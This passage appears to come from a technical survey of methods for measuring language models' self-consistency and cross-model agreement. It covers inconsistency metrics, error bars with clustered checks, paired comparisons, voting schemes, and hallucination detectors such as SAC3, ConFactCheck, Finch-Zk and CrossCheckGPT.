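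Set size also makes it hard to compare benchmarks. *LogiConBench* describes earlier tests of logical consistency as too easy, with the best models already above 95% accuracy. A model that answered 95% of separate questions correctly would get every answer right in about 82% of sets the size of ConsistencyBench's. The rest of the gap between 95% and 46.7% most likely comes from harder questions.

### Counting loops instead of pairs

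For relations that put things in order, such as "is before" or "is east of", a tester can look for loops in the answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* does this for 12 models, most of them from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The models compared every ordered pair in a list, which for 20 items means 380 answers. A program then arranged the items in an order that fitted the answers well and counted the answers that pointed the other way:

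inconsistency = reversed answers / (N(N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of items. With 20 items, the divisor is 190, the largest number of answers that could ever need reversing. A score of 100% therefore means that half the answers point the wrong way. GPT-4o's score of 4.2% on one list corresponds to eight reversed answers out of 380, or 2.1%. The scores are upper bounds, because finding the best possible order is too slow for long lists and the program only approximates it.

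The table gives results for six of the models on three lists of dates, named as in the paper, and a list of 20 American cities.

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |
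| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 56.4% | 83.7% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 59.4% |

Model size does not predict these results well. Qwen3-235B has almost 30 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but scored worse on three of the five measures. Reasoning did not always help either, since o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o on all three lists of dates.

The researchers attribute many of the east–west errors to negative longitudes, because models have trouble deciding whether −82° or −91° is further east. But a model that always misread the minus sign would reverse the whole east–west order without creating any loops, so its inconsistency rate would be 0%. Llama 3's rate of 82.2% suggests that it misread the sign only some of the time.

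In a second group of tests, the prompt supplied enough information to determine every answer. The researchers again label the results "inconsistency", but their formula calculates error rates, so a model that reversed the whole map would now score 100%. Given the coordinates of 20 places on a fictional map, GPT-4o and o4-mini made no errors. When the prompt gave each place's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o's error rate was about 72% in both directions, while o4-mini's was 0% east–west and 3.2% north–south. On a family tree of 11 people, the error rates were 2.0% for o4-mini, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2. These figures can't be averaged with those in the table, because they measure errors rather than inconsistency and have a different divisor.

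### Should a model be consistent when it is wrong?

*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* argues that consistency is desirable only when a model's answers are right. A model that has learned a fact should concentrate its probability on one answer and repeat it, while one that hasn't should spread its probability over several answers, so that its replies vary. Inconsistency in wrong answers would then warn users that the model was guessing.

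The study measures this with multiple-choice questions. After a model answers an open question, the researchers ask the same question 20 more times with five options: the model's own answer, three similar wrong ones and "unsure". The consistency score is the share of the 20 in which the model chooses its original answer. For facts that the model has probably seen in training, they combine the scores into

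NCCR = CR × C₁ − WR × C₂

where CR and WR are the shares of right and wrong answers, and C₁ and C₂ are the average consistency scores for each. The abbreviation stands for "net consistently correct rate".

This ideal is useful in practice because repeating or rewording a question can catch a wrong answer only if the answer changes. The 26 models in the study did tend to be more consistent when right than when wrong. But models that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no examples and 0.51 when it included examples of answering "unsure". Larger models were also more consistent when wrong. These results suggest that the models fell far short of the ideal and that making a model more consistent may entrench its errors.

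A stronger objection is that the criterion can give a high score to random answers. For questions that no model could have learned to answer, such as the birth date of an invented person, the study's score is 1 − (1 − UR) × C₃. Here UR is the share of replies in which the model declines to answer or says nothing useful, and C₃ is its consistency when it gives a wrong answer. A model that invents a different date every time has C₃ = 0 and gets the same perfect score as one that always admits it doesn't know, although the second model is clearly better for someone who asks only once.

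KonTest shows the problem with real data. A model is "inconsistent when wrong" if its wrong answers to equivalent yes-or-no questions fall in contradictory pairs, where a tester can detect them. The share of errors exposed is (c/2)/e, where c is the contradiction rate for pairs and e is the error rate. For questions about places, this share was 83% for Falcon, 58% for Llama 2, 39% for Gemini and 26% for GPT-3.5. Falcon is easily the best of the four by this standard, even though its answers to the two question templates were nearly unrelated.

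The share of exposed errors is still worth reporting because it shows how many errors a consistency test will miss. It isn't a good training target, because a model can raise it by making its errors less stable, which helps only users who ask again. Correcting an error or replacing it with "I don't know" helps users even if they ask only once.

### Comparing two models on the same checks

In KonTest's results for places, Gemini failed 11.4% of its 1,762 valid checks and Falcon failed 15.8% of its 1,589. Falcon had fewer valid checks because it gave more unusable replies. If the 173 missing checks were unusually easy or hard, the comparison would be unfair, so the tester should make sure that both rates cover the same checks before concluding that Gemini is more consistent.

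The missing checks can't reverse this result. Gemini failed 201 checks in total, so even if it passed all 173 checks missing for Falcon, its rate on the shared checks would be 201/1,589 = 12.6%, still below Falcon's. A tester who has the raw answers can drop any check that is invalid for either model and recalculate both rates.

The next step is to find out whether the difference could be due to the choice of facts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For a rate r measured on n independent checks, the standard error and the 95% margin are

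SE = √(r(1 − r)/n)

margin = 1.96 × SE

This gives margins of 1.5 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Falcon. Their ranges don't overlap, so the difference looks secure.

The formula assumes that every check provides new information. But KonTest's checks come from only 50 chains of places, and most of Gemini's clashes between separate conversations count three times. An awkward name or a faulty link in Wikidata can also affect every check in its chain.

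If checks in the same chain have an average correlation of ρ, and each chain has m checks, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Gemini has about 35 checks per chain. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 4.4, so the margin roughly doubles.

| | Gemini Pro | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken / valid checks | 201 / 1,762 | 251 / 1,589 |
| Rate | 11.4% | 15.8% |
| Margin if checks are independent | ±1.5 | ±1.8 |
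| Range | 9.9–12.9% | 14.0–17.6% |
| Margin if ρ = 0.1 | ±3.1 | ±3.6 |
| Range | 8.3–14.5% | 12.2–19.4% |

The ranges now overlap. The assumed correlation of 0.1 is plausible because Gemini's triple-counted clashes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.04 across a chain, and anything else the checks share could raise it.

Reported margins of error are often too small. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. The tester therefore can't guess the correction without looking at the data. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported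 ones.

### Testing the difference

The tester should compare two models by calculating a range for the difference between their rates, because overlapping ranges for the individual rates don't prove that the models are equally consistent. Gemini and Falcon differ by 4.4 points. The margin of error is 2.3 points if the checks are independent and 4.8 if they are clustered with ρ = 0.1, so with clustering the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard.

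Even this margin treats the two results as if they came from different questions. Both models answered about the same places, and some places are probably harder for both. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × R)

where R is the correlation between the two models' scores. The more the models struggle with the same facts, the more precisely the tester can measure the difference between them. If R were 0.3 for Gemini and Falcon, the margin would fall from 4.8 to 4.0 points, and the difference would be significant again. Rajan and colleagues published their code and data, so a tester could calculate ρ and R instead of assuming them.

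In an invented example of pairing, two models answer the same 200 question sets, each based on a different fact. Model X contradicts itself on 40 sets (20%) and model Y on 55 (27.5%). If these are treated as separate samples, the difference is 7.5 percentage points with a margin of error of 8.3, which is inconclusive. But both models fail on the same 30 sets, X alone fails on 10, and Y alone fails on 25. The 30 shared failures and 135 shared passes don't affect the difference between the models, so a paired comparison rests on the split between 10 and 25. This reduces the margin to 5.7 points, which is enough to conclude that Y contradicts itself more.

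When sets contain different numbers of valid checks, resampling is easier than working out a formula. It also handles related questions correctly, as long as the tester resamples whole facts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. For a test like KonTest, the procedure would be:

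1. Put everything derived from one chain into a single group, including its paraphrases, repeats and checks, for both models.
2. Draw 50 groups at random from the 50, returning each group before the next draw. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate both models' inconsistency rates on the groups drawn, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the range to report.

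Even chains can be related. KonTest uses places from ten countries, and two villages in the same province share most of their chain. If a model has trouble with one province, its results will be worse for every village there. Grouping by country is the cautious choice, but ten groups are too few for a reliable range, so a new test should include more countries.

*evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind. The library also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters when many models are compared. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally consistent, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would produce about two "significant" differences on average.

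Before trusting these results, the tester can run the whole comparison on two sets of answers from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test. If the procedure often finds a significant difference between the two sets, the margins are too small or something other than the model changed between the runs.

### Where to spend a limited budget

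More checks on the same facts reduce the margin of error only slightly. With ρ = 0.1, Gemini's margin of 3.1 points would fall to 2.8 even with unlimited checks on each of the 50 chains. Doubling the chains to 100 would reduce it to 2.2.

Repeating each question helps more, but the benefit is limited. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Asking every question K times instead of once then multiplies the variance of the average score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Asking twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

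Setting the temperature to zero instead of running repeats can increase the part of the variance that repeats can't reduce. In a similar true-or-false example from Miller, it triples that part by turning close decisions into fixed answers.

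## Comparing the models' answers with one another

When several models answer the same questions, a tester can compare the answers themselves as well as the models' inconsistency rates. If one model places Colmar in Germany and another doesn't, the tester knows without an answer key that at least one of them is wrong. This catches some errors that checks within a single model miss. For example, model D passed all six Colmar checks, but it disagreed with models A and B on four questions each.

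### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the share of comparisons in which two models give incompatible answers to the same question. Four models form six pairs, so seven questions allow 42 comparisons.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models answering yes | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Models answering no | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs that disagree | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
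| Majority vote | tie | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The models disagree in 16 of the 42 comparisons, or 38%.

These disagreements set a minimum number of errors. On Q1, two models are wrong whichever answer is right. On Q2, Q5, Q6 and Q7, at least one model is wrong, so at least six of the 28 answers (21%) are wrong in total. The true number is higher, at ten (36%), because most of the models are wrong on Q2 and Q7.

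For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ on yes-or-no questions,

(e₁ + e₂)/2 = d/2 + b

where d is their disagreement rate and b is the share of questions that both get wrong. This is the formula for contradictions within one model with d in place of c, and the comparison again reveals only d. Averaged over the six Colmar pairs, d/2 is 19.0% and b is 16.7%, which add up to the average error rate of 35.7%. The tester can estimate b as before, by looking up a sample of the questions on which the models agree.

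As with contradictions within one model, a disagreement may come from an ambiguous name such as "Ireland" instead of an error.

### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote on the seven Colmar questions gets four right, gets Q2 and Q7 wrong, and ties on Q1, while models A and B each get six right. Models C and D give the same wrong answer on three questions, and on each of Q2 and Q7 a third model gives it too.

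The voted answers can also contradict each other. If a tie counts as a no, the vote gives the same answers as model C, and those answers fail both transitivity checks.

Majority answers can be inconsistent even when each model's own answers are consistent. Suppose three models answer whether Colmar is in Haut-Rhin, whether Haut-Rhin is in France, and whether Colmar is in France. The first answers yes, yes, yes; the second yes, no, no; and the third no, yes, no. Each model is consistent, but the majority answers are yes, yes and no, which break the chain rule because the first two imply that Colmar is in France. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A tester who combines models' answers by voting should therefore run the consistency checks on the majority answers too.

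### KonTest's weighted vote

Rajan and colleagues tried two kinds of vote with KonTest's four models. A plain majority vote increased the number of missed facts from 274 to 323, while a vote that gave more weight to models with fewer past contradictions reduced it from 274 to 185. The starting count of 274 is slightly below the 290 in KonTest's main results, probably because the votes covered slightly fewer cases.

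It may seem odd that a majority did worse than the models did separately, but the treatment of ties could explain it. KonTest asks only about true facts, and the plain vote counts a tie as a no, so every tie is an error. If each of four models independently affirms a true fact with probability p, the chance that at least three do so is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The table shows how often the vote would then miss a fact.

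| Missed by one model | Missed by vote, ties count as no | Missed by vote, ties broken at random | Missed by vote, ties count as yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 18.1% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| 28% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

When ties count as no, the vote misses fewer facts than a single model only if that model misses less than about 23% of them. KonTest's models failed to affirm 28% of place facts on average across the two templates. At that rate, the vote would miss 12% more facts than a single model. It actually missed 18% more, so the tie rule probably explains much of the increase.

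Counting every tie as an error also casts doubt on the success of the weighted vote. Unequal weights break most ties, and any tie that now comes out as yes is an improvement. Breaking ties at random would reduce the missed facts from 28% to 19.1%, a fall of 32%, which matches the fall from 274 to 185.

The match is partly luck, because the calculation treats the models as independent and applies to single questions, while KonTest counts a fact as missed only if neither wording gets a yes. Still, Rajan and colleagues' result doesn't show that past contradictions are a good basis for weights. A vote with random tie-breaking would be a fairer comparison than one that counts ties as no.

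Another problem is that KonTest has no negative controls, so a model that always answered yes would receive the highest possible weight. Falcon, which tended to answer yes, had the second-lowest contradiction rate on places. The weighted vote may therefore be more accurate or just more likely to result in yes.

A tester who has labelled questions can instead train a program to choose among the models' answers. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The program's inputs included the similarity of the answers, each model's stated confidence and its accuracy on earlier questions. On four benchmarks, the program's average accuracy was 4.6 percentage points above the best single model's and 8.1 above a majority vote's, so the majority vote was 3.5 points less accurate than the best model. Training used about 3,200 questions with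 known answers, which a tester without an answer key would not have.

### Rewording the question and asking a second model

Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that repeatedly answered that 3691 is not a prime number, on the false grounds that it is divisible by 7 and 13. The same model answered correctly when asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and 3691, and a second model answered the original question correctly.

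SAC3 combines both remedies:

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question, then checks that each has the same meaning as the original.
2. The model under test answers the rewordings. A second model, the verifier, answers the original question and the rewordings.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer. It gives a score of 0 if the two pairs are equivalent and 1 if they aren't. Comparing answers alone wouldn't work, because a "no" to "Is 3691 divisible by a smaller number other than 1?" agrees with a "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?"
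4. SAC3 averages the scores and flags the original answer if the total is above a threshold.

The total is

Z = Z₁ + λ(Z₂ + Z₃)

where Z₁ is the average for the tested model's answers to the rewordings, Z₂ is the verifier's score on the original question, Z₃ is its average on the rewordings, and λ sets how much the verifier counts.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 250 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, and people labelled its answers as right or wrong. The table shows how well each method ranked wrong answers as more suspect than right ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The verifier is Guanaco 33B, an open model from 2023.

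| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question to GPT-3.5 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Put the rewordings to GPT-3.5 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Put the rewordings to Guanaco | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Combine both models | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording helped on both datasets, but the second model helped only on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues explain that this verifier did better than GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, while GPT-3.5 was competitive on NQ-open.

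They also used two sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions in one set are about whether a number is prime, and the correct answer is always yes. Those in the other are about whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and the correct answer is always no. When every answer under test was wrong, the smaller verifier, Falcon 7B, detected 89.8% of the errors about primes but only 21.0% of those about senators. Guanaco detected 94.4% of the errors about primes and 45.6% of those about senators.

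Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results on senators to the verifiers' refusals, but a tendency to answer yes would also produce this pattern. A verifier that always said yes would contradict every wrong answer about primes, where the correct answer is yes, and none about senators, where the correct answer is no. KonTest found this tendency in another version of Falcon 7B. Mixing questions whose correct answer is yes with ones whose correct answer is no would distinguish between the two explanations.

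### Checking a long answer piece by piece

A long answer can contain one false date among many true facts. *Consistency Is the Key*, by Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), describes ConFactCheck, a method that turns each fact back into a question. The paper's example is the sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006."

1. Software marks the names, dates and numbers in the text.
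2. A small language model writes a question for each one, such as when Argentina won the World Cup.
3. Either the original model or a different one answers the questions.
4. GPT-4.1-mini compares the new answers with the text. Here the new answer includes 2022 instead of 2006, so ConFactCheck flags the dates.
5. If an answer matches, the software looks at the five most likely options for each word of it. If they have similar probabilities, it flags the fact anyway, because the model may have been guessing.

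Most of the study's tests query the original model again, so they measure consistency within one model. The exception is a test in which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B checked biographies written by GPT-3. ConFactCheck scored 0.86 and 0.85 out of 1, where a higher score means finding more errors with fewer false alarms. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares a text with other texts on the same subject, scored 0.92 and 0.90.

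ConFactCheck's main advantage is that it needs fewer model calls, averaging 3.8 per answer on short factual questions, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. Choosing the right facts to ask about seems to matter little. When Gupta and colleagues picked words at random instead of names and dates, the scores on three question-answering datasets changed by 0.02 at most.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, compare whole answers from several models instead. Their tool, Finch-Zk, works as follows:

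1. It varies the prompt, for example by rewording it or asking for a longer answer, and sends each version to a randomly chosen model. By default it collects ten answers.
2. It splits the original answer into sentences.
3. A judge model compares every sentence with every collected answer, and gives 0 if the answer supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither.
4. Finch-Zk takes a weighted average for each sentence, and labels the whole answer as non-factual if any sentence scores high enough to count as a contradiction.

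In one example, a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrongly listed his doctorate as from Berkeley instead of Brandeis. Finch-Zk flagged that sentence and passed the other ten.

Goel and colleagues tested Finch-Zk on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the errors. They report a relative improvement of 6–39% in F1 score over other methods. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found. Finch-Zk scored 49.2 on sentences and 65.1 on whole answers. The 39% gain was over GPT-4 judging each sentence without other evidence, which scored 35.4. SelfCheckGPT scored 46.8 on sentences and 62.0 on whole answers, so Finch-Zk's gain over it was only about 5%.

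Using several models raised these scores only slightly. When all the comparison answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet, F1 fell from 65.1 to 62.0 on whole answers and from 49.2 to 48.5 on sentences. Changing the judge to Llama 4 Scout raised F1 on whole answers to 76.3. A tester with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a better judge than from a wider range of models. On a set of difficult science questions, checking an answer with Finch-Zk cost 36 times as much as generating it.

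### Ranking models by support from other models

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) uses cross-model agreement to rank the models themselves. Each model writes biographies of the same people, and eight "evidence models" each write 20 versions of every biography. A judge then decides whether each version supports each sentence of the original. A model's score is the average share of unsupported sentences, so a lower score is better.

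Evidence from more self-consistent models counts for more. The weight of evidence model j is proportional to

e^(−Sⱼ/T)

where Sⱼ measures how often the model's own samples fail to support each other, and T controls how sharply the weights differ. As in KonTest's vote, a model that repeats the same mistakes can earn a high weight.

The test ranked ten open models and compared the result with an overall ranking from ten existing benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.82 with weights and 0.77 without. Ranking the models by self-consistency alone gave a correlation of 0.66. Cross-checking also did better than self-checking on 90% of separate groups of biographies. This shows that the result doesn't depend on which people the biographies describe, but with only ten models, it could still depend on which models were tested.

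The method assumes that independent systems are unlikely to produce the same false detail. But four of the models derive from Llama 2 7B and four from Mistral 7B. If a false detail in one model's answer came from its base model, the answers of up to three other models with the same base could support it.

A stronger model may score too low because its peers' answers may not support its correct details. The study tested this by adding GPT-4, which was much stronger than the evidence models. For individual biographies, the correlation between the unweighted scores and a check against Wikipedia fell from 0.82 to 0.77. With weighted scores, it stayed at 0.82, so weighting helped in this test.

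### How surprised a second model is

A second model can evaluate an answer without writing one of its own. The tester gives the verifier a question and another model's answer, then checks how likely the verifier considered each word. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this as a measure of surprise:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pᵥ)

Here T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and pᵥ is the probability that the verifier gives each token. For a two-token answer, the surprise is 1.2 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and 10 if they are 0.5 and 0.02. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns 1942 a low probability.

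Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU's academic questions, surprise scored 0.73, on the same scale as in the SAC3 results, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. A larger gap in accuracy between the two models didn't improve the result, and some of the best pairs were models of similar size from different developers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a stronger verifier did help, probably because the verifier must have learned the fact.

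Simply checking whether the two models gave the same answer worked better. The table covers pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Different answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Measuring surprise takes less compute than having the verifier write its own answer, because the verifier only has to read the existing one. The difference matters for long replies but is almost zero for yes-or-no answers, which are a single word. Measuring surprise also requires access to the verifier's probabilities, and it can penalise a correct answer for unusual wording.

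### Do different models make different mistakes?

All these methods depend on the models making different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only 0.14% of the time. If each model still has a 10% error rate, but all three are wrong on 4% of the questions because of a common misconception and their other errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong 4.8% of the time, about 35 times as often.

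The four models tested in KonTest all failed the same consistency check four to six times as often as chance would predict. Of the errors KonTest found, which are failed consistency checks, 65.7% were unique to one model and 1.1% were common to all four. Most errors would be unique even by chance, because each model passed most of the checks. If the failures were independent, with each failed check counted once, about 70% would be unique and 0.2–0.3% would be common to all four.

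Some of those joint failures may come from faulty questions, such as a chain that uses "Ireland" in two senses. A check that every model fails is a good place to start looking for mistakes in the test. KonTest's count also leaves out facts that several models denied in both wordings, because those answers don't contradict each other.

Checking a model's answers against another model's is most useful for self-consistent errors, which don't become rarer as models get larger. These errors seem to be specific to each model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

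That figure is low, but Llama wasn't necessarily right the other 90.4% of the time. It could have given a different wrong answer or varied between several. The low figure also isn't evidence that the models' errors are independent. Open questions have many possible wrong answers, so two models with unrelated errors would rarely settle on the same one.

Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect errors from a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the score rose from 0.825 with Qwen's own activity to 0.845 when they added that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, or 0.879 when they added that of Llama 3.1 70B instead. Unlike a plain comparison of answers, this method requires labelled examples and access to the models' internals.

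In other pairs, checking one model with another fails. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, Gorbett and Jana's surprise measure scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that the models shared gaps in their knowledge. Goel and colleagues also warn that agreement among models may amplify shared biases.

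These measurements come mostly from small models released between 2023 and 2025, so they don't establish how often the strongest current models share errors. Those models make fewer mistakes, and the ones they still make may come disproportionately from ambiguous questions or false claims that are common in training text. Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only if the models were trained on different sources.

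### Repeated errors vary between models

The share of errors that a model repeats affects how much a tester gains from asking another model. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers to each question from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When none of the three was correct, it classed the error as repeated if at least two matched.

Repeated errors made up 16–30% of all errors for Dream 7B, depending on the dataset, and 59–77% for the other three models. Disagreement between samples was almost useless for detecting repeated errors, with scores of 0.34 to 0.55, but scored 0.80 to 0.96 on the rest. Darshan and colleagues point out that this gap follows partly from their definitions, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. The gap was smaller with measures that didn't reuse the same calculation, but it was still present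 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Dream and another model, LLaDA 8B, got the same 347 questions wrong. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of them and Dream on 84, and both repeated their errors on 67. If the models repeated errors independently, you'd expect about 60, so knowing whether LLaDA repeated an error helps little in predicting whether Dream did. This is encouraging for cross-model comparison, although it doesn't show how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

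### Detecting consistency instead of correctness

A method that looks for inconsistent answers may detect inconsistency well but errors poorly. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Hallucinations* with 16 older open models and several multiple-choice benchmarks. They varied the prompts, for example by shuffling the options, and measured "prompt multiplicity", where different prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

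Two models can have the same accuracy but very different multiplicity. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time. But the Llama 2 model changed its answer to 60.5% of the questions under at least one prompt, compared with 31.0% for the Llama 3 model. Most of the Llama 3 model's errors would therefore remain if the prompt changed.

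Ganesh and colleagues then examined four error detectors on three benchmarks, for a total of 12 combinations. They tested whether a detector's average score differed between right and wrong answers, and between answers that were stable across prompts and answers that weren't. The difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant in six combinations, and the difference between stable and unstable answers was significant in 11. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, none of the detectors separated right answers from wrong ones.

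The test compares averages across models, so a detector could still be useful on individual answers. The detectors also used answers from only one model at a time. Comparing models can reveal a model's stable error if another model doesn't share it, but misconceptions are hard to detect this way too, because models that learned the same myth from the web will each repeat it under every prompt, and their answers will agree.
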